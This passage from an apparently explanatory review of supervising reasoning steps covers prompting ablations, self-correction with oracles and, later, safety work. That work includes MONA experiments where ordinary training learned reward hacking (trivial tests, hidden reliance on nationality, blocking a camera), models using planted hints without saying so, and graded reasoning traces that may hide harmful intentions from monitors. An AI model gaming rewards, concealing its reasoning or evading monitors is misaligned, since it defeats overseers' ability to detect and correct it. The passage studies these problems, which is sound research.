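The abstract says that invalid steps keep "over 80-90% of the performance" of valid ones. For GSM8K answers, this figure is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%. But the model gets 15.4% right without any steps, and the examples deserve no credit for that part. The share of the *gain* that survives is

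(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 73%.

Accuracy with invalid examples is still surprisingly high. The model also didn't copy the bad reasoning when it reached a right answer, since its steps in those cases were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it the expected form, with relevant steps in a sensible order.

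The suggestion that there is probably no systematic difference between valid and invalid examples goes too far. The two prompts gave different results on 196 problems, and the valid examples did better on 134 of them, the invalid examples on 62. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. Valid reasoning in the examples does help, though less than one might expect.

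The examples in the last two rows of the table have wrong final answers as well as irrelevant steps. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the steps, they carried the new numbers through to the end, so the chocolate example concludes with 21 instead of 39. Because the examples with invalid steps kept the right answers, some of the harm in these two rows may come from showing the model answers that don't fit the questions. The row with wording from another problem is better evidence that relevance matters, because its answers stay right and it still scores 6.7 points below the row with invalid steps.

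*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) later reported a similar pattern in models trained on long reasoning traces with altered steps. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. Models trained on traces with inserted steps wrote longer responses with more reasoning vocabulary, but their accuracy fell to the base model's level or below. Longer output alone therefore does not explain why traces help.

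### Self-correction with and without the answer

In *self-correction*, a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again. The review is a process instruction, and early papers reported that it raised accuracy considerably. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these papers had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model had to try again only if its answer was wrong.

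Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this oracle, for up to two rounds of revision. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the oracle | Revised, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
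| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every result improved with the oracle and got worse without it. Simple arithmetic explains why the oracle can only help. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

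accuracy without the oracle = *a* − *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

accuracy with the oracle = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

The oracle removes the term for spoiled answers, so accuracy can't fall however badly the model reviews its work. It can even rise if the model doesn't review anything. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose that GPT-3.5, whenever the oracle said it was wrong, had picked one of the options it hadn't tried yet at random. Two such guesses among the four remaining options would find the right one half the time, for a final accuracy of

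75.8% + 24.2% / 2 = 87.9%.

The actual figure was 89.7%, so nearly all of the apparent self-correction on this test could have come from elimination. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, more than the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

A model can correct its answer and still reason badly. Huang and colleagues illustrate successful self-correction with a question about Christina, who needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags for $24. GPT-3.5 first multiplied 0.75 by the 12 friends who would come, which allowed for the absences twice and gave $18. In its review, it said it had been wrong to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although that figure is in the question. It then took three quarters of 16 and got $24. This counts as successful self-correction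 if only the answer is checked, but a grader of the steps would object that the review misidentified the mistake.

The losses without the oracle depend partly on the wording of the prompt. The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told the model to find problems with its answer, which presumes that there are some. With three prompts that were more neutral, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points on GSM8K after two rounds. That is one to three of the 200 questions tested, so the result is better described as no benefit than as harm. But Llama-2 lost at least 20 points with the same prompts, so the leading wording doesn't fully explain the losses.

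Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. One involved *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate among three copies improved on a single answer, but it also used more responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, below the 88.2% from a majority vote over independent responses.

The other involved a weak first prompt. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The feedback prompt then supplied this requirement by asking the model to look for missing concepts, which accounted for most of the original gain. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the missing requirement to the first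 prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

A survey published the following year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running a program, and after large-scale fine-tuning. These findings are compatible with the oracle results, since the true answer is extremely reliable external feedback. However, someone asking a mathematics question usually doesn't have the answer, while a programmer can run a test in real use.

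GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But newer experiments still use oracle feedback. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to look for counterexamples in a number game and then tested them on competition mathematics. When an answer was wrong, they told the model so and let it try again, up to five times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

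On AIME 2025, the original 8-billion-parameter model solved 10 of the 30 problems (33%) in this way, and the trained version solved 18 (60%). The reported *p*-value of 0.0386 is consistent with ten problems that only the trained model solved and two that only the original solved. Both models received the same feedback, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that training made the smaller model better at trying something new. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gain from 73% to 80% was not statistically significant. Neither result shows that a model can notice its own mistakes, because the researchers pointed them out each time.

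### Removing one instruction at a time

Removing a prompt's parts one by one is another way to find out what it does. *ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that combines two models. A small program estimates how hard a question is. For easy questions, the system uses one answer from GPT-5.1, the "fast" model. For medium questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "slow" model, also checks that answer. For hard questions, the slow model writes five solutions, and a scoring formula chooses among those and the fast model's answer.

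The prompts contain very different process instructions. The fast model has to use at most three steps and avoid correcting itself. When checking an answer, the slow model has to follow a protocol: restate the answer, validate each step, give a verdict, and correct the answer if necessary. When solving a hard problem, it has to check its own work before finishing. Ma and colleagues removed these instructions one at a time and measured accuracy on MATH and on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks:

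| Prompts | MATH | Loss on MATH | Loss on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.2% | – | – |
| Fast model: no step limit | 97.4% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fast model: no "avoid self-correction" | 97.6% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Slow model: no verification protocol | 96.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow model: no check of its own work | 96.1% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Generic prompt without structure | 95.3% | 2.9 | 2.5 |

On MATH, the losses from removing each of the four instructions separately add up to 4.8 points, but replacing the whole structured prompt with a generic one lowers the score by only 2.9. On BBH, the separate losses add up to 4.0 points, and the generic prompt lowers the score by 2.5. The loss from removing one instruction therefore can't be treated as that instruction's contribution, which is how Ma and colleagues treat it when they conclude that the verification protocol "contributes +1.3%" on MATH.

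Removing instructions one at a time can overstate or understate their combined effect. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to find mistakes and another to fix them, and the score rises by two points only when both are present. Removing either one lowers the score by two points, so the separate losses add up to four, but removing both lowers it by only two. Now suppose two instructions lead the model to catch the same mistakes. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other still works, but removing both lowers it by two points. In both cases, the loss from removing one instruction doesn't show how much credit that instruction deserves. A factorial design, which tests the instructions in combination, could distinguish these cases.

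The ODAR figures are hard to explain even with this in mind. The table lists the generic prompt under the slow model, so perhaps it replaced only that model's instructions. The relevant losses would then be 1.3 and 2.1, which total 3.4, still more than 2.9. But these two instructions can't depend on each other in the way just described, because the protocol applies only to medium questions and the self-check only to hard ones, so their losses should add up. Perhaps the generic prompt does something useful of its own, or a structured prompt with a missing part works worse than a plain one.

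It may also be noise. Ma and colleagues give no error bars for these results, and two other tables in the paper give the complete system's accuracy on MATH as 96.7% instead of 98.2%. That 1.5-point discrepancy is larger than three of the four single losses. These results are consistent with the structured prompts being somewhat better than a generic one, but they aren't precise enough to rank the individual instructions.

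The instructions also changed things other than the method of checking. Removing the fast model's step limit increased its response time by 34%, presumably because it wrote more. The prompts told one model to avoid correcting itself and the other to check its work, and accuracy fell when either instruction was missing. Whether self-checking helps may therefore depend on what else the system does with the answer.

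### Testing whole prompts in a number game

Jhaveri and colleagues, who ran the mathematics retries, asked a more limited question about prompts and answered it more reliably. They adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and finding out whether each one fits. Many people guess a rule like "even numbers going up" and test only triples that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These triples also fit the real rule, "any three increasing numbers", so testing them doesn't reveal the mistake. In the original experiment, only 6 of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 found it eventually.

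In the new version, a model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for 45 turns. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to take a property of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* tells the model to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The models played 80 games with each prompt.

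The abstract reports that these prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match only the models in thinking mode, which write a long reasoning trace before each reply. Averaging the published results for each group gives:

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |
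| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

(Three Qwen3 models count twice because they played in both modes.)

Jhaveri and colleagues used paired permutation tests to check whether such differences could be due to chance. The test pairs each result under one prompt with the corresponding result under another. If the prompt makes no difference, swapping the results within a pair shouldn't matter, so the researchers swapped them at random 50,000 times and counted how often the difference was as large as the real one. They also corrected for the number of tests. The gains in thinking mode were statistically significant. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal did slight harm.

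This is a better approach than inferring causes from a list of small losses, because it treats each prompt as a single intervention and tests only whether it worked. It doesn't show why a prompt worked, since Dual-Goal changes the answer format and the wording of the feedback as well as the goal. Most of the thinking models also wrote more under the new prompts. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-8B's output rose from about 1,090 to 1,720 tokens per turn. But length can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3-14B wrote almost the same amount under Dual-Goal (1,192 tokens against 1,179) and its success rate rose from 34% to 58%.

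The study also measured the process, using the ratio of tested triples that contradicted the model's current guess to tested triples that fitted it. A higher ratio means less confirmation bias. Both new prompts usually raised the ratio, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Part of the rise follows directly from the instructions, though, since Think-in-Opposites practically tells the model to test contradictory triples.

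Outcomes sometimes improved when the process did not. With the ordinary prompt, turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59% and left its ratio almost unchanged. Reducing confirmation bias may well help, but it clearly isn't the only way to do better in this game.

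The definition of success could matter here too. A game counts as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model doesn't identify it as right and later moves on to another rule. A prompt that makes the model try more varied guesses could raise this score without making the model better at identifying the right one. Counting only the final guess would help to separate more varied guessing from better identification of the right rule.

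### Step-by-step prompts for models trained to reason

In 2022, asking a model for steps changed what it did, because it would otherwise have answered immediately. Models trained to reason now write steps without being asked, so a request to "think step by step" changes much less. Wang and colleagues already saw signs of this in Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked solutions to both kinds of task they tested. None of their alterations to the examples had a significant effect on the model.

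The steps can still matter a lot. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in the number game from 6% to 21% under the same prompt. However, it also increased output from about 8 to about 1,090 tokens per turn, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of reasoning from that of extra computation.

More specific instructions also still help on some tasks. The prompts in *Failing to Falsify* helped the very models that were already writing long traces. Those prompts gave the models a strategy they weren't using, rather than just telling them to reason. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues wrote a structured prompt for a puzzle in which chess queens must not attack each other, and the average accuracy of seven open models rose from 37.4% to 90.0%. The relative gain was 245% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 67% for the one with 120 billion. A larger model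 probably has less room to improve, which alone would reduce its relative gain.

On MATH, ODAR's structured prompts scored about three points higher than a generic prompt. None of these experiments tests "think step by step" on its own, so we can't tell from them how much it still helps a reasoning model. It most likely helps very little on problems where the model would write out its reasoning anyway, but that is an inference from what the models already do.

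Worked examples may even hurt such models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes cases in which a reasoning model copied ideas from an example that only looked similar to the test question. In one case, the example was about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which the paper treats as a misapplied shortcut.

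The conclusion is correct, though, for an eight-digit number that uses each of these digits once. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. Because 36 is even, the difference must also be even, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four digits that add up to 29, but the largest four add up to only 26. The model may have copied the 18 without working this out. If so, its statement was true but its reason for making it was bad, and a grader would have to decide which to mark.

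## The safety case for supervising steps, and whether written steps are evidence

Researchers have mostly tested step feedback by counting right answers, but its early advocates also wanted it for safety. They expected it to keep a model's methods understandable and to remove a reason for the model to manipulate whatever measures its results. Few of the accuracy experiments tested either claim, and both claims concern the steps a model takes, which may differ from the steps it writes.

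### Understanding and tampering

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in 2022 that people can understand a system built from steps they endorse, because each step has a role that makes sense on its own. If developers instead adjust all the parts together to raise one overall score, a part can stop doing the job its designers gave it. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that adjusting the parts together would almost always give a better score, so developers will be under pressure to do it.

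Uesato and colleagues point out that process feedback also requires understanding the task. Engineers can optimise the layout of a chip by measuring its area and power consumption, but they would need detailed expert knowledge to give feedback on each design decision. Process supervision is therefore hardest to provide for tasks that people understand poorly, which is where it would be most reassuring. Understanding each step doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, either. A long program can behave in ways its programmers didn't expect, even if every line is readable.

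Uesato and colleagues illustrate the argument about tampering with an assistant whose training rewards users' total satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could raise the total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose instead that users rate each action separately, and each rating is used to reinforce or discourage only that action. The assistant might still influence its users, but their higher ratings later would no longer reinforce the earlier nudge. Developers could instead penalise manipulation directly, but only where they can detect it.

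Mathematics is a poor place to test this argument because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. Uesato and colleagues note that in other fields, an undesirable action such as manipulating a user may raise the score.

### The "negative alignment tax"

An *alignment tax* is the performance developers give up by choosing a safer method. If the safer method solves 70% of problems and the other solves 75%, the tax is five points. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer, and their PRM had beaten their ORM by 5.8 points, so they concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

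Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer, but they measured only accuracy. They deliberately did not train a policy with either reward model, so no policy could learn to exploit one. Their comparison also leaves out the cost of the human step labels, and they say it is unknown how broadly the result will hold outside mathematics.

### Training that ignores later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, came closer to testing the tampering argument at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be later. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards,

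ordinary credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The code earned a reward for passing the tests. These invented scores show how the two kinds of credit differ:

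| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct but very simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the simple tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes that incentive, though it doesn't favour the thorough tests here.

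Both methods used exactly the same rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues ran each ten times. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests. It earned more of the reward it was trained on than the MONA model did, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and the researchers believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

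In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training produced decisions that were more accurate than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the accuracy of these decisions fell sharply. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as decisions can be without it.

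The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still didn't mention it. The monitor's feedback on the rewriting step therefore seems to have had little effect. This experiment is good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes an incentive to tamper, but much weaker evidence that approving steps teaches a model to take good ones.

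The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using the project's released data, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% for an ordinary agent and 0.0% for a MONA agent. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time, but its approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a real overseer would rarely have.

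Heath therefore tried approval from trained classifiers, which predicted whether an action belonged to intended or hacked behaviour. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

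Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because it can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. This lost reward is an alignment tax of the usual, positive kind, and in 2025 they didn't recommend accepting it for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering within a single step, so a model can still try to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

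### Approval that depends on the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the approval must not depend on observing what a step led to. This rules out much of what researchers call process supervision, and they cite Math-Shepherd's automatic labels as one example.

They tested what happens when approval breaks this rule. In the loan task, a frozen model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. The model in training no longer received credit for its own later decision, but nationality affected the decisions again because the model in training had learned to write text that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

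Monte Carlo step labels work the same way, since another model (the completer) finishes the solution and a program checks the result. Training on these labels rewards a policy for writing whatever makes the completer succeed. That may be harmless when the completer is solving a maths problem and the answer key is reliable, but it means Math-Shepherd's accuracy gains don't test the tampering argument.

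Labels from people who know the right answer are a less clear case. Nothing the policy does affects the reference answer. But annotators who know it may judge a step by the answer it led to, so the human labels from DeepMind and OpenAI can't show how well step feedback works when the overseer doesn't know the outcome.

The policy's incentives also depend on how training assigns credit to steps. When Uesato and colleagues used their PRM to train a policy, they treated each step as a separate episode, so later scores didn't affect the credit for earlier steps. This is the short-sighted half of MONA. VeriGate instead credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The policy would then have some incentive to write an early step that makes later steps score well, even if each step were judged independently.

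### Removing a step to see if the answer changes

Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Graders usually check only whether each step is valid, but a valid step may not have contributed to the answer, and an invalid step may have been decisive. To find out whether a step contributed, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

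Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models and asked each model to answer using the question and the remaining sentences. *Necessity* is the share of removals that changed the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that, given alone with the question, led the model to its original answer.

On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a necessity of 1.7% and a sufficiency of 88.9%. One of its traces lists an older man's recent heart procedure, mottled foot rash, kidney injury and raised count of one type of white blood cell, and then diagnoses cholesterol embolisation. Removing a step like this almost never changed the answer, so a reader can't assume that the blood count helped to decide the diagnosis.

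Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative", but the result has other explanations. The model still has the question, so it may solve it again. The procedure removes only one sentence, so a later sentence that states the diagnosis would normally remain. Several findings may also each be enough to support the diagnosis, in which case removing one sentence from a careful doctor's reasoning wouldn't change the diagnosis either.

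They reject the last explanation with a calculation. If *k* separate lines of reasoning are each sufficient, removing a step can disrupt at most one of them, so they conclude that necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, so they infer that it used at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, which would be absurd. But their inequality implies *at most* 1,000. Two lines are enough for a necessity of zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

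Other evidence suggests that steps are often redundant. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that about a third of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces propose something new to try, and that randomly deleting 10% of the steps before training other models on the traces did very little harm. A trace can matter as a whole even if no single step does. When Wei and colleagues had a model write its steps after the answer, the benefit of the steps disappeared.

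Basu and Chakraborty also report very high necessity for some models, and conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. Their best example is o4-mini, with a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on the film reviews. The sufficiency figure is hard to believe, because the model had the review and only two possible answers, and even random guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. More likely, many of the follow-up requests returned no readable answer and the program counted these as changed answers.

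On a news classification task in the same study, correcting an error in how the program read answers reduced Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Such errors tend to raise necessity, so they are unlikely to explain the low figure on the medical questions, but they do make the comparison between types of training unreliable. Basu and Chakraborty also classify one of Grok-4's modes as lacking this kind of training partly because of its low necessity, which further weakens the comparison. They note that its developer hasn't disclosed how it trained the model.

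A more informative test varied the task and kept the models the same. Claude's necessity was 3% on artificial reviews that contained a single clue and 35% on those with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Two of the other three models showed a similar increase. Models may rely more on their written steps when the question alone doesn't determine the answer, but the increase could also occur because their answers to ambiguous reviews are less stable under any change to the prompt.

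### Planting a hint

Another kind of test gives the model information it shouldn't need. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints about the answer in questions and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. The models acknowledged the hint on average about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, though the rate was often below 20%. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the training method than on size.

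A model that uses a hint without acknowledging it can still write a valid argument for the hinted answer. Someone who marked every step would find nothing wrong, and the trace error would be zero, but the trace would omit what determined the answer. The loan experiment shows the same problem with a fact the model was supposed to ignore. The applications differed only in nationality, and the rewritten text gave other reasons for a different decision.

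Hint tests have limits too. They can show that a trace omitted one known influence, but not that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. And because researchers choose and plant the hints, the way traces mention them may not be typical of how they mention ordinary influences. Still, for most uses of a trace, a reader needs to know about this kind of omission. If a medical model's answer depended on a note in the patient's file suggesting a diagnosis, a valid argument that never mentioned the note would be misleading.

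### When the trace itself earns a reward

If the written steps aren't necessarily the ones that produced the answer, rewarding them could improve the writing without improving the reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI reported experiments showing that strong supervision of traces can make them less informative about a model's intentions while the model continues to misbehave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the company's resulting recommendation against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the traces of the most advanced reasoning models.

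This seems to contradict OpenAI's position in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The two positions partly concern different uses of a trace: Lightman and colleagues wanted to make the steps correct, while the later work was about monitoring the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Rewarding correct algebra might make the algebra more reliable without affecting what else a model discloses. But penalising a model for mentioning a bad intention discourages it from mentioning the intention, whether or not the intention remains.

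The chess experiments by Kim and colleagues somewhat support this distinction, since step rewards made the models' claims more accurate. But a program could check those claims, and a grader that judges whether reasoning sounds good has no comparable check. Nobody tested whether the traces also revealed more or less about anything the reward didn't cover.

Leaving traces out of the reward doesn't guarantee they will stay informative. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han, Lee and Do in which ordinary RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Kim and colleagues also found that outcome rewards made models contradict their own analysis more often. Choosing one kind of supervision is therefore not enough to give developers both good steps and informative traces.

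### What laboratories have said about grading traces

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the *monitorability* of readable traces, meaning how well an overseer can use them to catch misbehaviour, as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs, but that researchers worry monitorability may not survive changes in training methods, data or scale.

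In 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had both accidentally exposed reasoning traces to graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least Anthropic's second such incident. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic relied little on monitorability in its risk report, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

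OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders could see reasoning traces, and found that they had seen them during part of the training of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this did little harm. The affected grader was used for 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured change in the graders' scores when they could see the traces, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

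Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, and says that it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. A small effect on rare but important statements would be harder to detect. The review imagines that a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower reward each time. The share of all attempts in which this happens would be

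1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or about one in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Average scores would hardly change, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to leave such statements out. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also deliberately graded traces in experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any released model had. The properties it measured, such as how confident the traces sounded, didn't change substantially. This is reassuring about those properties, but a model's tendency to mention a harmful goal might change at a different rate.

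Anyone evaluating a model's traces needs to know whether graders saw them during training and what they marked down. Suppose an evaluator finds fewer statements of bad intentions in a new model's traces than in its predecessor's. If graders never saw the traces, the new model may really have fewer bad intentions, but if they marked such statements down, it may only have stopped writing them. The same doubt applies to a fall in trace error when the trace grader used in training resembles the one used in the evaluation.

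A developer's assurance that graders didn't see a model's traces helps, but it isn't enough to show that the traces are informative. Redwood Research points out that rewards for final outputs can also change how a model writes its traces, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. A new model can therefore learn to write uninformative traces from an older one, even if no grader ever saw the new model's traces.

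## How to design a study that isolates one intervention

An experiment isolates an intervention when its *arms*, the conditions it compares, differ only in that intervention. Any other difference that could explain the result is a *confound*. Language model researchers have an advantage over medical researchers running trials, because they can give the same model the same problem twice without the first attempt affecting the second. However, a new reward or prompt usually also changes how much text the model produces and how much computation it uses, so it is easy to introduce confounds by accident.

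### What to keep the same

The small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues is a good template for reward models because it put different labels on identical solutions. Other comparisons show what can go wrong:

| Keep the same | A comparison in which it differed |
|---|---|
| Problems | DeepMind's PRM got step labels only on problems that the majority vote had answered wrongly, while its ORM learned from all of them |
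| Solutions | OpenAI's large PRM and large ORM had no training solutions in common |
| Starting model | DeepMind's PRM started from its ORM's parameters |
| Source of labels | Lee and colleagues used human step labels in mathematics and a model's step labels in the 14 subjects |
| Output length | The Dual-Goal prompt in the number game of Jhaveri and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's output from 1,088 to 2,143 tokens per turn |
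| Number of responses | Debate among three copies of a model beat a single answer, but lost to a majority vote when both used nine responses |

In reinforcement learning, researchers can't keep the solutions the same, because the policies generate different ones after the first update. Researchers can fix the starting model, the training problems, the sampling settings and the rule for choosing which version of the policy to test. Uesato and colleagues kept the policy from whichever of five rounds had the lowest final-answer test error, which favours methods whose error fluctuates more between rounds. It is safer to decide in advance when training will stop and test the final policy.

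Researchers can also score the same stored solutions in two ways and compare the updates each would produce. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does this for a rule that adjusts rewards for length. The rule flipped the sign of a solution's advantage in 0.30% of cases with right-or-wrong rewards and in 11.73% with graded rewards. The solutions were identical, so the difference must come from the form of the reward. The paper cautions that this doesn't reproduce training, where such differences would change later solutions.

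### Matching compute

Whether a step reward beats an answer reward can depend on what "the same amount of training" means. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, with a version that also had a Monte Carlo step reward. They cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each. The step reward for a segment was the change in the estimated chance of success. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over twelve random seeds (a seed determines the chance elements of a run):

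| What both arms had the same amount of | Accuracy with the step reward, relative to ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Updates to the policy | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.9 points |

The continuations used 91% of all the tokens, so a token budget that allowed 584 updates of ordinary GRPO allowed only 50 with the step reward. The gap in training time is smaller because generating text takes less time than training on it.

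Comparisons at equal updates, equal time and equal tokens are all legitimate, but they measure different things. Comparing at equal updates shows whether the step reward makes each update more useful. Comparing at equal time or equal tokens shows whether the step reward is worth the time or tokens it uses. If a paper reports only one of these comparisons, the same method can look good or bad depending on which one it reports.

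The result mainly concerns small models that write short solutions. The step rewards were also computed from final answers, so the result doesn't show whether it would be worthwhile to have someone read the steps and assign the rewards, which would take the reader's time but require no continuations.

Prompting studies have the same problem on a smaller scale, because telling a model to check each step makes it write more. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators in draft guidance to control costs because more reasoning effort can inflate a score. The simplest precaution is to report tokens and model calls for every arm and give the ordinary prompt the same budget, for example by sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

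### Matching labels

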